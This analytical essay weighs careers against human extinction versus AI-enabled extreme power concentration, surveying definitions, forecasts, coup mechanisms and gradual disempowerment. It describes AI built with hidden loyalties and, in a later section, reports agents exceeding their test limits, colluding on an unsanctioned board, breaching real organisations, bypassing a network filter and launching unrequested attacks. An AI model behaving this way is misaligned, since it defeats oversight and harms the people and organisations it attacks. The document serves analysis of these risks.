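# Extreme power concentration or human extinction: which risk to work on

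## What the choice is between

People who choose a career for the sake of humanity's long-term future have to decide which danger to work on. The best-known candidate is human extinction, in which every human being dies and leaves no descendants. A newer candidate is extreme power concentration, in which a very small group of humans makes all the important decisions about the future, with no check from anyone else. A graduate might face this choice between two job offers. One is from a group that tries to prevent pandemics, including engineered ones that might kill everybody. The other is from a group that tries to stop company bosses and heads of state from using artificial intelligence (AI) to seize power. She can accept only one, and she wants the one where she would do more good.

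### Comparing two uncertain jobs

Neither job is certain to succeed, so she has to compare uncertain options. The standard method is to calculate each option's expected value by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. The expected loss from a disaster is its probability times the value lost if it happens, allowing for how long the loss lasts. Suppose, for illustration, that a long and good future is worth 100 points, an empty one 0, and one under a lasting tyranny 40. Extinction would then mean a loss of 100 points, and tyranny a loss of 60. If the chance of extinction by pandemic is 2% and the chance of tyranny is 3%, the expected losses are 2 points and 1.8 points, so the pandemic is the slightly bigger problem.

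The bigger problem is not necessarily the better one for her to work on, because she cannot remove either risk by herself. Her decision should depend on marginal value, the good that one more person or dollar does given what others already do. Suppose that pandemic prevention is a large field where she would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million, while in the small field of power concentration she would lower the chance of tyranny by two in a million. Her work on pandemics is then worth 0.0001 points (100 × 0.000001) and her work on power 0.00012 points (60 × 0.000002). The difference is small, and if she is a gifted virologist, her personal fit (how much she would achieve in a role compared with others who might fill it) could easily reverse the result. A tyranny worse than an empty universe would also change the calculation, because it would score below zero and losing the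 good future to it would mean losing more than 100 points.

The points also depend on an unstated decision about whose lives to count. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly in deciding what to do now, and strong longtermism is the view that they matter most. For someone who counts only people alive today, the loss from extinction is about eight billion lives, and the loss from tyranny is whatever those people suffer under it. If later generations count as well, the size of either loss depends mainly on how long it lasts. That is why permanence recurs in the definitions that philosophers and AI researchers have proposed.

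### Where the idea comes from

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, classified risks by their scope (personal, local or global) and intensity. He called a risk endurable if its victims can recover or find ways to cope, and terminal if it kills them or irreversibly ruins their prospects. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Their bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe occurs when that outcome happens, whether through extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future.

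Under Bostrom's distinction, a tyranny can be either endurable or existential. One of his examples of an endurable disaster is a Nazi-style Reich that lasts for a decade, which would be horrible but would leave humanity able to recover. A global and permanent Reich would be an existential catastrophe even though humanity survived. Bostrom placed such regimes in two of his four classes. In "crunches", human life goes on but never reaches "posthumanity", his word for a far more capable successor stage. One example is a fundamentalist world government that stays in power through surveillance or mind control and halts technological progress. In "shrieks", posthumanity arrives but in a very narrow form, which could happen if a small group controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals. The other two classes were "bangs" (sudden extinction) and "whimpers" (a slow and irrevocable loss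 of the things people value). *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) relabels the scheme as human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. It also argues for Maxipok, the rule of thumb that one should maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe.

In these schemes, tyranny is one of many entries. The economist Bryan Caplan gave it its own chapter, *The totalitarian threat*, in 2008. According to the chapter, totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power. They used most of it to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. Extreme power concentration differs from this kind of totalitarianism because it depends on who decides, not on what rulers try to do to their subjects, so it would include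 a ruling group with no interest in remaking anybody.

Caplan had sketched his argument three years earlier on Econlib (2005), an economics website. He argued that totalitarian regimes last only if they manage succession, and that contact with freer countries demoralises the successors, so the great political danger is movement towards world government. In Econlib (2008) he warned that people who look to a world government for protection from other global catastrophes could help bring about something worse. If he is right, the graduate's two prospective employers might sometimes work against each other. His idea of a lasting regime was also looser than Bostrom's. He assessed the risk of a world totalitarian government that survives for a thousand years or more, whereas Bostrom's grid classes a tyranny as endurable if it falls after a thousand years and humanity can recover.

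In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) listed three forms of existential catastrophe: extinction, unrecoverable collapse, and "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation remains intact but locked into a terrible form with little or no value. Many later writers use this last term. Ord divided dystopias further by who wants them, as an EA Forum entry on the term explains. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, some of the people living in an enforced dystopia want it, and most or all of those living in a desired dystopia do. A world ruled by a dictator against its people's will is an enforced dystopia.

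The careers charity 80,000 Hours profiled the subject under an older name in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, which refers readers to Caplan's chapter and Ord's book. Its 2025 profile, *Extreme power concentration*, moved the emphasis from totalitarian government to advanced AI and rated the problem among the most pressing in the world. The charity ranks AI takeover first on its list. In an AI takeover, AI systems rather than any humans seize control of the future, whether or not humans survive.

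### Two definitions of extreme power concentration

80,000 Hours considers power extremely concentrated when a small number of people have the power "to make all of the important decisions about the future". Present inequality is large but falls far short of this. When its profile was written, almost six billion people lived in countries without free and fair elections, and the three richest men owned around $1 trillion. But no country earned more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earned as much as 1%, so no one could make those decisions for everyone.

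The profile's story about an imaginary company, Apex AI, shows how the threshold could be crossed without a coup. Apex builds systems that do AI research as well as human scientists. The US government, afraid of China, merges all American AI development under an Oversight Council, and Apex gets three of the nine seats and the contract for the council's security and advice systems. Six years after the breakthrough, Apex's AI drafts most proposals, its models assess them, and its security protocols determine what the other members see. The executives could take over the council openly, but they don't need to because every major decision already goes their way. Elections and laws can survive in a world like this, but it still meets the definition, which depends on who actually makes the decisions.

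Stead and Hobbs propose a more elaborate test in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. They start from the sociologist Max Weber's account of power as the ability to carry out one's will despite resistance, and add three conditions. First, AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power. Second, that power must severely disempower a majority of people. Third, the disempowerment must become structurally entrenched in a self-reinforcing order that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. By entrenchment they mean, for example, a ruler whose loyal AI systems replace the generals and officials who could once have removed him, or a public whose strikes no longer exert pressure because machines do the work.

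The definitions differ most in how they treat time. A clique that ruled the whole world for five years and then lost power would meet the 80,000 Hours definition while it ruled, but not the one from Stead and Hobbs, because people did reverse its rule. 80,000 Hours also expects extreme concentration to be hard to undo, but treats this as a likely consequence rather than part of the definition. That makes risks easier to compare, because anyone who builds permanence into the definition has already counted it in the probability, and would count it twice by multiplying again for how long the harm lasts. The definition at the head of this section therefore follows 80,000 Hours, except that it leaves the cause open, so Caplan's world government would qualify even if AI played no part in its rise.

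Many people use terms similar to "extreme power concentration" for something much milder. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who considered a risk called "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". It covers AI-driven concentration of power and resources that leads to greater inequality. A world could have a great deal of this concentration and inequality while elections still removed governments and courts still broke up monopolies. That would be neither extreme power concentration nor an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Someone who predicts either has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

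### Five hard cases

A coup in one country that leaves rival countries independent is the easiest case to exclude from extreme power concentration. Only ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, according to a study that 80,000 Hours cites, and they took power only in Ghana. AI might let an equally small group capture a much stronger state, for instance if a government trained its military systems to obey one official instead of the law. 80,000 Hours would still not call that extreme power concentration, because no institution today makes all the important decisions, not even the most powerful government. Stead and Hobbs write of "global" disempowerment, which suggests that they would exclude it too. But a group that seized the American or Chinese state while that country led in AI might go on to dominate the others, so preventing such a coup counts as work on extreme power concentration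 at an early stage.

Suppose instead that one democracy comes to dominate the world, with fair elections at home and no foreign power able to resist it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that almost all global power might end up with a single country, company or person. Part of the reasoning is that a small economic lead can become huge, even with no difference in policy or talent, if growth rates rise as economies get larger. When two economies follow the same exponential growth path a few years apart, the ratio between them stays constant, but when growth rates rise with size, the ratio widens.

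The two definitions give different results for this country. The 80,000 Hours definition requires power to be held by a small number of people, so it excludes a country with two hundred million voters unless its government is already highly centralised or someone later seizes it. Stead and Hobbs count a country as an actor and list geopolitical hegemony among their concerns. If the dominant democracy has a twentieth of the world's population and its position is unshakeable, the rest of the world is a disempowered majority and the case meets their definition. This report does not count it as extreme power concentration, because voters at home still check their rulers. That check may not help people abroad much, and a single successful coup would turn such a world into one of extreme power concentration.

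A benevolent world dictator meets the 80,000 Hours definition because one person decides everything. Her kindness affects how bad the outcome is, but it is still extreme power concentration. Stead and Hobbs's definition is harder to apply. Its wording requires sufficient power to disempower a majority, while their explanation requires that the actor use the power in that way. A dictator who could overrule every parliament on Earth but never did so would meet the first version and might fail the second. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales uses "domination" for illegitimate power over others, and notes that on one established view of domination, the mere ability to control people is enough. That view fits the concern about power concentration better, since subjects who depend on a ruler's restraint have no check on her if she changes her mind.

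Her rule may still fall short of an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's verdict on a small group with a superintelligence depends on the group's values, and a dictator with good enough values might squander little of humanity's potential. So extreme power concentration need not be an existential catastrophe, nor does every existential catastrophe involve concentrated power, since extinction leaves nobody in power. Extinction nearly always counts as an existential catastrophe, while extreme power concentration counts only if it is both lasting and very bad.

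Bales distinguishes an AI takeover that humans survive from a group of humans using AI to seize power. In his terms, the survivors of an AI takeover might suffer domination, "incapacitation" (losing the ability to get food and shelter and to build a good life), or only "disenfranchisement", in which daily life goes on but humanity no longer influences the direction of civilisation. A human dictator disenfranchises nearly everyone as an individual, but humanity as a species keeps its influence through that one person, whereas it has none after an AI takeover. An AI takeover that humans survive therefore falls outside extreme power concentration, and it is an existential catastrophe if the loss of humanity's potential is drastic and permanent.

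80,000 Hours concedes that the boundary between a human power grab and an AI takeover is less clear in practice than in theory. It expects many scenarios to mix human and AI power, and does not think either is obviously much worse than the other. For example, a dictator might leave behind AI systems that enforce his wishes after his death. No living human would be making decisions, but the systems would still be enforcing a human's values. Whether this is called a human power grab or an AI takeover changes little for the people under it. The distinction may matter to someone choosing what to work on, because the precautions against a fault in how engineers train AI systems are partly different from those against a plot by the people who own them.

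### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the fifth case, in which people lose control of their civilisation bit by bit, without any AI system or human group planning it. The paper starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well for two reasons: people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and these systems depend on people. In the United States, for example, pay for labour has stayed near 60% of national income for over a century and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so to earn revenue, firms have to sell to people who earn wages.

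Both reasons weaken if cheaper AI replaces the workers. Most income no longer goes to wage earners, so production responds less to what they want. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens think. Firms that keep humans in charge of decisions lose business to firms that don't, so even reluctant managers have to hand decisions to AI. One objection is that people would notice and vote to protect themselves. Kulveit and colleagues reply that losses of human influence spread from one system to the next. Companies that profit from automation can spend the proceeds on shaping law and public opinion, which weakens the political defences meant to restrain them.

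They distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, but their share of influence shrinks towards nothing and most economic activity serves ends unrelated to them. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford necessities. The authors regard even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of human potential and think the process could plausibly end in extinction.

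The strength of this argument depends mostly on whether institutions have served people's interests because they needed people. Kulveit and colleagues offer some historical support, citing work on how states that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers came to invest in schools and extend political rights. That history is better evidence that need produced those rights than that the rights would vanish without it, since voters and courts might defend them once they exist. Kulveit and colleagues also remark that the effect of this dependence is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen institutions without it, which also means that nobody has been able to test the claim.

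Gradual disempowerment in its pure form is not extreme power concentration, because no human group ends up in charge, and it is not quite an AI takeover, because nothing seizes control. It can still be an existential catastrophe, in Ord's terms an undesired dystopia, which none of its inhabitants wanted. But if the owners of the AI systems keep command of them while everyone else loses economic and political weight, the same pressures lead to extreme power concentration, with a handful of people holding all the power that remains. 80,000 Hours therefore treats gradual disempowerment and power concentration as heavily overlapping problems, and the graduate who took the job on power concentration might find herself working on both.

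## How likely each catastrophe is

### Why killing everyone is hard

A disaster that killed 99.9% of humanity would still leave eight million people alive. This is the main reason extinction is much less likely than mass death. To cause extinction, a disaster would have to reach remote islands, ships at sea and isolated peoples, or leave the survivors so few and so badly off that their descendants died out.

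The risk of human extinction from natural hazards must be far below 1% per century. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 3,000 centuries, and at a 1% risk per century, the odds of surviving that long would have been about one in twelve trillion (0.99 multiplied by itself 3,000 times). People who worry about extinction this century therefore worry mostly about human inventions, such as nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and advanced AI. These are too recent for our long survival to be evidence that they are safe.

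A nuclear war would first kill people in and around the target cities. Many more would starve if soot from the fires dimmed the sun and harvests failed. In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that more than five billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia. With a death toll of that size, close to three billion people would survive.

An engineered pandemic might come closer to causing extinction, because someone could design a pathogen to be worse than any that evolves naturally. It would still have to infect nearly everyone. People isolate themselves during a plague, some are resistant, and infection slows as survivors become fewer and farther apart. Very few groups have ever wanted to kill all of humanity, since that would include their own members.

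Misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) doesn't fit this pattern. Unlike a virus, AI systems that controlled the world's industry could search for survivors. They could also kill survivors as a side effect of using the land and energy that people need to live. Researchers disagree about whether such systems would have any reason to kill everyone.

### Forecasts of extinction

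In the summer of 2022, 169 people put numbers on these differences in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, and the rest were mostly specialists in particular risks. They made forecasts alone, argued about them in teams and then revised them. A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000. These were the median forecasts for 2100:

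| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, superforecasters | Catastrophe, specialists | Extinction, specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.07% | 8% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3% | 1% |
| AI | 2.1% | 0.38% | 12% | 3% |
| Any cause | 9% | 1% | 20% | 6% |

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was more than fifty times as likely as extinction through nuclear war, but an AI catastrophe was less than six times as likely as extinction through AI. For pathogens, the specialists put this ratio much lower than the superforecasters did. Both groups considered AI the most likely cause of extinction.

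The tournament's AI figures are now mainly of historical interest. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July of that year. Their error about the speed of AI removes one reason to think the danger is remote, though it does not prove that they were wrong about the danger itself.

Ord's estimates in *The precipice* are older still, and broader because they include futures in which people survive in permanent misery. For the hundred years from 2020, he put the chance of existential catastrophe at about one in ten from misaligned AI, one in thirty from engineered pandemics and one in a thousand from nuclear war. These were his own judgements after years of study. He gave no separate figure for dystopia, so his list gives no way to compare the risks of extinction and tyranny.

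The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its latest results on catastrophe, from a survey in May and June 2026, appear in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The survey asked how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe, again defined as the death of 10% of humanity within five years, in two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and the median expert put the risk at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, and the figures rise to 1%, 5% and 10%. The median expert also put the risk of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% in the rapid scenario, so most of the danger they saw there came from AI.

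The tournament's specialists thought AI was a quarter as likely to cause extinction as to cause a catastrophe. Applying that ratio to the 2026 catastrophe figures gives a 2.5% chance of extinction through AI by 2100 in the rapid world and 0.5% in the slow one. These estimates are only a rough guide to the scale of the risk, because they combine forecasts from two groups questioned four years apart.

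People who work on these risks full time give much higher numbers. In February 2026, the median estimate among 59 people at a meeting on existential risk was a 25% chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" before 2100, and the middle half of estimates ranged from 14% to 50%. Most of them had chosen this work because they already thought the danger was large. One respondent put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, so the 25% may be a poor guide to the chance of extinction.

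### How a few people could take power

Nobody can run a country alone, so anyone who wants to seize power needs the help, or at least the silence, of a great many people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this obstacle to extreme power concentration. The paper considers AI systems far more capable than those of 2025. These systems would outperform the best human experts at planning, persuasion, weapons design and hacking, and could control robots that replace soldiers.

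Tom Davidson of the institute Forethought explained the older obstacle to seizing power in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview. He relied on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which treats a military coup as depending on what soldiers expect each other to do. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so they try to join whichever side they expect to win. A small faction can succeed if the rest of the army believes that everyone else has already accepted the new rulers. But the plotters then have to govern. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that eventually returned power to civilians because discontent was widespread and the country could not function without the people who were unhappy.

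Both difficulties come from a need for people. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and civil servants can delay an order or tell a journalist about it. A ruler who can replace them with machines that obey him loses little if they refuse. Large projects have also needed many people. According to 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. The leaders of such organisations have to offer aims that their staff can tolerate, but they would not have to if the work were done by AI.

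Davidson and colleagues describe several ways in which AI systems could end up serving a few people. A head of state might have military and government systems built to obey him personally, and defend this as ordinary command. The leaders of an AI company might give their systems a hidden loyalty to themselves, which could pass into later systems that the army buys. Or a few officials or executives might keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to outwit everyone else. Davidson suggested on AXRP that a tenth of an automated force might be enough to seize power if it were secretly loyal to a plotter and the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

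Davidson expects company leaders to find seizing power harder than presidents would. A company would have to keep its plan secret for years, while any new method of testing might expose it. It would also need influence over hundreds of specialised military systems, built by different contractors and inspected by people already looking for Chinese spies. A president can act openly and claim that the law is on his side. Davidson considers China and Russia especially at risk, since their leaders have already concentrated much of the power in their own hands.

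AI could also concentrate power by concentrating wealth. About half of the world's income, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, according to 80,000 Hours. If AI did most of that work, a large part of the money might go to the few companies that supplied it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* lists chip suppliers and data-centre owners as other possible winners. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the coup report, told 80,000 Hours that wealth would also become easier to convert into power. A billionaire who wants a million workers today has to find, persuade and organise them, and no one can quickly produce more people. With AI workers, he could buy more computing power and run more copies.

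In the extreme case, one country or company becomes richer than the rest of the world combined. According to 80,000 Hours, to leave everyone else far behind, the leader would have to start with more than half of world output, give up the gains from trade, stop its technology from spreading and be willing to set a precedent that factions at home might later follow. These conditions are demanding, so total economic dominance looks less likely than a coup. A smaller lead could still bring a great deal of political influence.

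The remaining route is the weakening of people's ability to understand what is happening, which may begin without anyone planning it. If technology changes faster than voters or legislators can follow, only those with the best AI will know what is going on. They could also mislead others deliberately, through persuasion campaigns or AI advisers that favour the companies that built them. Hadshar imagines an America that still holds elections, but where parties pick their candidates with the help of biased AI systems, voters without jobs choose whoever promises the most generous handouts, and a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

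Hadshar expects power to become extremely concentrated only if several of these things happen together. Confusion makes a coup easier to hide, a coup gives its leaders more wealth, and wealth buys more control over information. The overall probability is hard to calculate because each step makes the next more likely, so multiplying their separate probabilities would give too low an answer.

### How often coups succeed and democracies fail

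The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010. Of these, 227 succeeded, almost four a year. Most took place in poor countries with weak institutions. Successful coups almost never happen in mature democracies.

Democracies more often fail gradually, when an elected leader fills the courts and legislature with loyalists until nothing restrains him. Davidson's clearest example is Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades and was widely regarded as authoritarian by 2020. The Varieties of Democracy Institute at the University of Gothenburg found 45 countries moving towards autocracy in 2024 and only 19 towards democracy. Vanessa Boese and colleagues found in *How democracies prevail* (2021) that once a substantial decline had begun, only about one democracy in five avoided breakdown. Wealth seems to protect democracies.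 Adam Przeworski observed that no democracy richer than Argentina was in 1975 had ever collapsed, though Turkey may since have become an exception.

These figures would suggest a very low risk for a rich, old democracy if the future resembled the past. But they come from a world in which every plotter needed human soldiers and officials. Advanced AI might change that, so the figures could understate the risk. They could also overstate it, because each concerns a single country. Nobody has ever ruled the whole world, so extreme power concentration, like human extinction, has a base rate of zero. Most of the regimes in these counts also faced foreign rivals and eventually fell, so even a successful coup is weak evidence about the chance of a lasting world tyranny.

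### Estimates for power concentration

Caplan made the first well-known estimate. In *The totalitarian threat*, he guessed that there was a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries never fell, and at 25% if it fell to one. A 5% risk spread evenly over ten centuries is only about 0.5% per century, far below most of the figures for AI. But Caplan was thinking about world government, genetic screening and longer-lived dictators, and did not consider machines that could replace a dictator's followers.

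In a July 2025 interview for Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments*, Davidson guessed that the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States over the next 30 years was "10% or something". He said existing political trends would have made the risk of a coup around 2% without AI. When asked about the next five years, he would not give a number. In the transcript accompanying The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, he said that automated AI research within three years and a seizure of power within five could not be ruled out.

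The 10% is one researcher's spoken guess about the United States, and he works on the subject because he thinks it is important. The probability of extreme power concentration also depends on how often the plotters would go on to dominate the rest of the world. An American coup would contribute 5% if they did so half the time, or 1% if they did so one time in ten. Coups elsewhere and concentration without a coup would add something to either figure. Davidson and colleagues think a coup in the leading AI country could lead to control of the world, but they do not estimate how likely this is.

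In the 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger group about a milder outcome. Respondents estimated how many of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040 by the Economist Intelligence Unit's classification. China and Russia are now. The median expert expected little change overall, but in the scenario with rapid AI progress gave roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies would join them, and a 5% chance that three or more would. Respondents who gave high counts thought AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. An authoritarian France or Italy would still have rivals abroad, so this outcome would fall far short of extreme power concentration. The survey therefore supports the claim that rapid AI progress endangers democracies, but it doesn't show how often the result would be global or permanent.

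These estimates put the risk of extinction through AI at about 2.5% by 2100 in a rapid world, and the risk of extreme power concentration through an American coup at perhaps 1% to 5% over 30 years. The ranges overlap, and other equally reasonable assumptions could reverse their order. Choosing a career because one risk looked a percentage point larger would be a mistake.

### Why power might stay distributed

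It is quite possible that every route to extreme power concentration will fail. AI may prove less capable than its makers hope, particularly at persuasion or improving itself. The worst scenarios usually involve an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems and one developer pulls rapidly ahead. If that process is weak, competitors can catch up, and several companies would then sell similar systems to anyone who could pay. The Centre for Future Generations adds that open-weight models, which developers release for others to run themselves, would also work against concentration.

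Competition between AI companies protects more against human power grabs than against AI takeover, Davidson argued on The Cognitive Revolution. If ten companies have equally good AI, a human coup needs several of their leaders to conspire, and one leader plotting a coup isn't evidence that the others are. But the companies use similar methods, so if one company's AI is misaligned, the others' may well be too, and the misaligned systems might cooperate. A world with many AI developers may therefore be fairly safe from human power grabs but still at risk of AI takeover.

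Most powerful people would also lose from someone else's dictatorship, so presidents, generals, judges and billionaires have reason to stop a rival, and they still have the means. Davidson thinks the danger could even end permanently. If the AI systems that run governments and armies obeyed the law instead of any individual, democracies might become more stable than they are now.

These defences depend on people noticing the danger in time. Legislators cannot stop a company from building secretly loyal systems if they don't know about them, and Davidson expects the critical period to last no more than four years, possibly falling between two American presidential elections. Competition among companies also does little to prevent gradual disempowerment, since workers can lose their economic influence whether there is one AI company or twenty. But that loss alone would not leave a handful of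 people making every important decision. On balance, distributed power is the likelier outcome. This is consistent with Davidson's estimate, which implies a 90% chance that the United States avoids an AI-enabled coup.

### MacAskill's two figures

The philosopher William MacAskill offered a much more lopsided comparison in an online discussion among longtermists in 2026. He put the chance that something happens by 2100 to stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars at under 1%, and the chance of an event by 2100 that meaningfully affects the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation at over 50%. These estimates don't imply that tyranny is more than fifty times as likely as extinction, because the second covers any event that meaningfully affects long-term value, not only tyranny.

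The first figure, 1%, leaves out cases in which humans die out but life from Earth still reaches the stars. AI could kill every human being and then settle the galaxy, and MacAskill's broad sense of "life from Earth" would include that AI. If a pandemic killed everyone, he thinks another intelligent species would probably evolve while Earth was still habitable, and it might reach the stars instead. The second figure covers tyranny and many other events that could change the long-term value of civilisation, such as an AI takeover, a wise constitution for the world or a widespread change in moral beliefs. MacAskill did not say that all these events would be bad.

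The two figures are little help with the graduate's choice, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that human extinction by 2100 has a probability of 8%, and that if it happens, there is a 90% chance that some successor reaches the stars. The probability that nothing from Earth ever does is then 0.8%, as MacAskill believes. Suppose also that extreme power concentration has a probability of 2%, and that other events raise the total chance of a major change in the future's value to 55%. Both of his claims are true in this example, yet extinction is four times as likely as extreme power concentration.

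MacAskill also conceded that people may not be able to predict whether an event will make the distant future better or worse. The probability of an event with predictable effects is therefore lower than his 50%, although he thought it was still much higher than the other figure. His comparison is an argument for paying attention to who or what controls the future, which includes more than human dictators.

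### Reasons to worry more about human power

Longtermists used to concentrate on extinction, but many now seem more concerned about human power grabs. The opening post of the same discussion listed several changes that might justify this shift, beginning with progress on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Ten years ago it seemed possible that AI would be unable to understand human goals at all, but language models can now work out what someone wants from a short, vague request. When they misbehave, their aims are often easy to recognise, as when they cheat to complete a task. If alignment works, AI becomes less likely to cause extinction but more useful to a dictator, because it reliably obeys its owners.

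Events between July and September 2026 make this argument much weaker. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses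 internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026).

A British government test suggests that newer models are not necessarily better behaved. The AI Security Institute ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation before its release, with the company's safeguards against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs, it completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment. The figure for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026).

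These incidents do not show AI systems trying to rule the world. METR judged that the main purpose of the Hugging Face attack was to learn how the test's scorer worked, which fits the claim that the aims of misbehaving AI are easy to recognise. But the agents still exceeded their limits, and hundreds of them cooperated without permission, as AIs do in many stories about AI takeover. Anyone who sharply lowered their estimate of misalignment risk because chatbots understand instructions should raise it again.

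The incidents may also slightly lower the risk of a human coup. On AXRP, the host Daniel Filan suggested that a company able to build secretly loyal AI should wonder whether the AI was really loyal to the company. Davidson was not convinced, since the company might have good tests for this. But he accepted that a plotter would have to put AI into the army quickly, and that fear of misalignment could discourage this. That fear is easier to justify after the summer of 2026. It is less likely to deter someone reckless, who might attempt a coup with unreliable AI and hand power to the AI by mistake.

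The opening post also gives the speed of AI progress as a reason to worry about power concentration. If AI went from useless to superintelligent within days, nobody would have time to plan a seizure of power. If progress were very slow, governments would have time to adapt. At the present speed, a few well-placed people can see what is coming and prepare to control it before institutions catch up. This is plausible, but legislators and journalists also have a chance to react in that time. Fast progress also raises the risk of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely in a scenario with rapid progress as in one with slow progress, partly because society would have less time to adapt. The speed of progress is therefore a good reason to worry about both risks, but not a good reason to switch from working on one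 to the other.

The opening post's point about American politics is stronger, because it mainly concerns human power. The federal government has opposed much safety legislation, which leaves company leaders with few constraints, and it has shown less respect for the separation of powers. People who aren't longtermists share this concern. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR 2026) surveyed 350 experts about AI's future, and their main worries included democratic backsliding and AI companies gaining power over the governments meant to oversee them.

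On 12 June 2026, however, the US government suspended access by all foreign nationals to two of Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This was evidence that the government can still restrain an AI company, but also that the executive can decide who may use the most powerful systems. Exclusive access is one of the dangers that Davidson and colleagues describe. Because American checks on power are weak, the same technology justifies more concern about people concentrating power than it would under stronger institutions. But Davidson had already cited unregulated companies and a poorly constrained president when he explained his 10%, so raising his figure because of the state of American politics would count the same factor twice.

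## What is lost if humanity dies out

Almost all of the eight billion people alive today will die within a hundred years even without a catastrophe. Extinction would kill them sooner and also prevent all later generations from living. Jonathan Schell and Carl Sagan, who both warned about nuclear weapons in the 1980s, drew attention to the loss of future generations, as The New York Review of Books recounts. Sagan estimated in 1983 that 500 trillion people might yet be born if humanity survived for another ten million years.

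### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Although he expected most people to disagree, Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. The surviving 1% could rebuild, Earth would stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. The last 1% of deaths would therefore prevent nearly all of human history from happening.

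With today's population, the 99% war would kill about 7.9 billion people, and the total war would kill another 80 million. Counting only these deaths, the step from peace to the 99% war is about a hundred times as bad as the further step to extinction. If we also count Sagan's 500 trillion future people, the step to extinction is more than 60,000 times as bad as the step to the 99% war. This comparison assumes that the survivors of the 99% war recover. *‘Humanity’*, a paper on what counts as extinction, describes a catastrophe that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but cannot rebuild the population. Humans would not yet be extinct in that case, but almost all of humanity's future would already be lost.

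In 2019, the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested Parfit's guess about public opinion. People in Britain and the United States generally did not think extinction was uniquely bad compared with a disaster that left some survivors. More of them did when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences, or told them the future would be extremely good. This suggests that many people overlook later generations rather than decide they don't matter.

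### Astronomical waste

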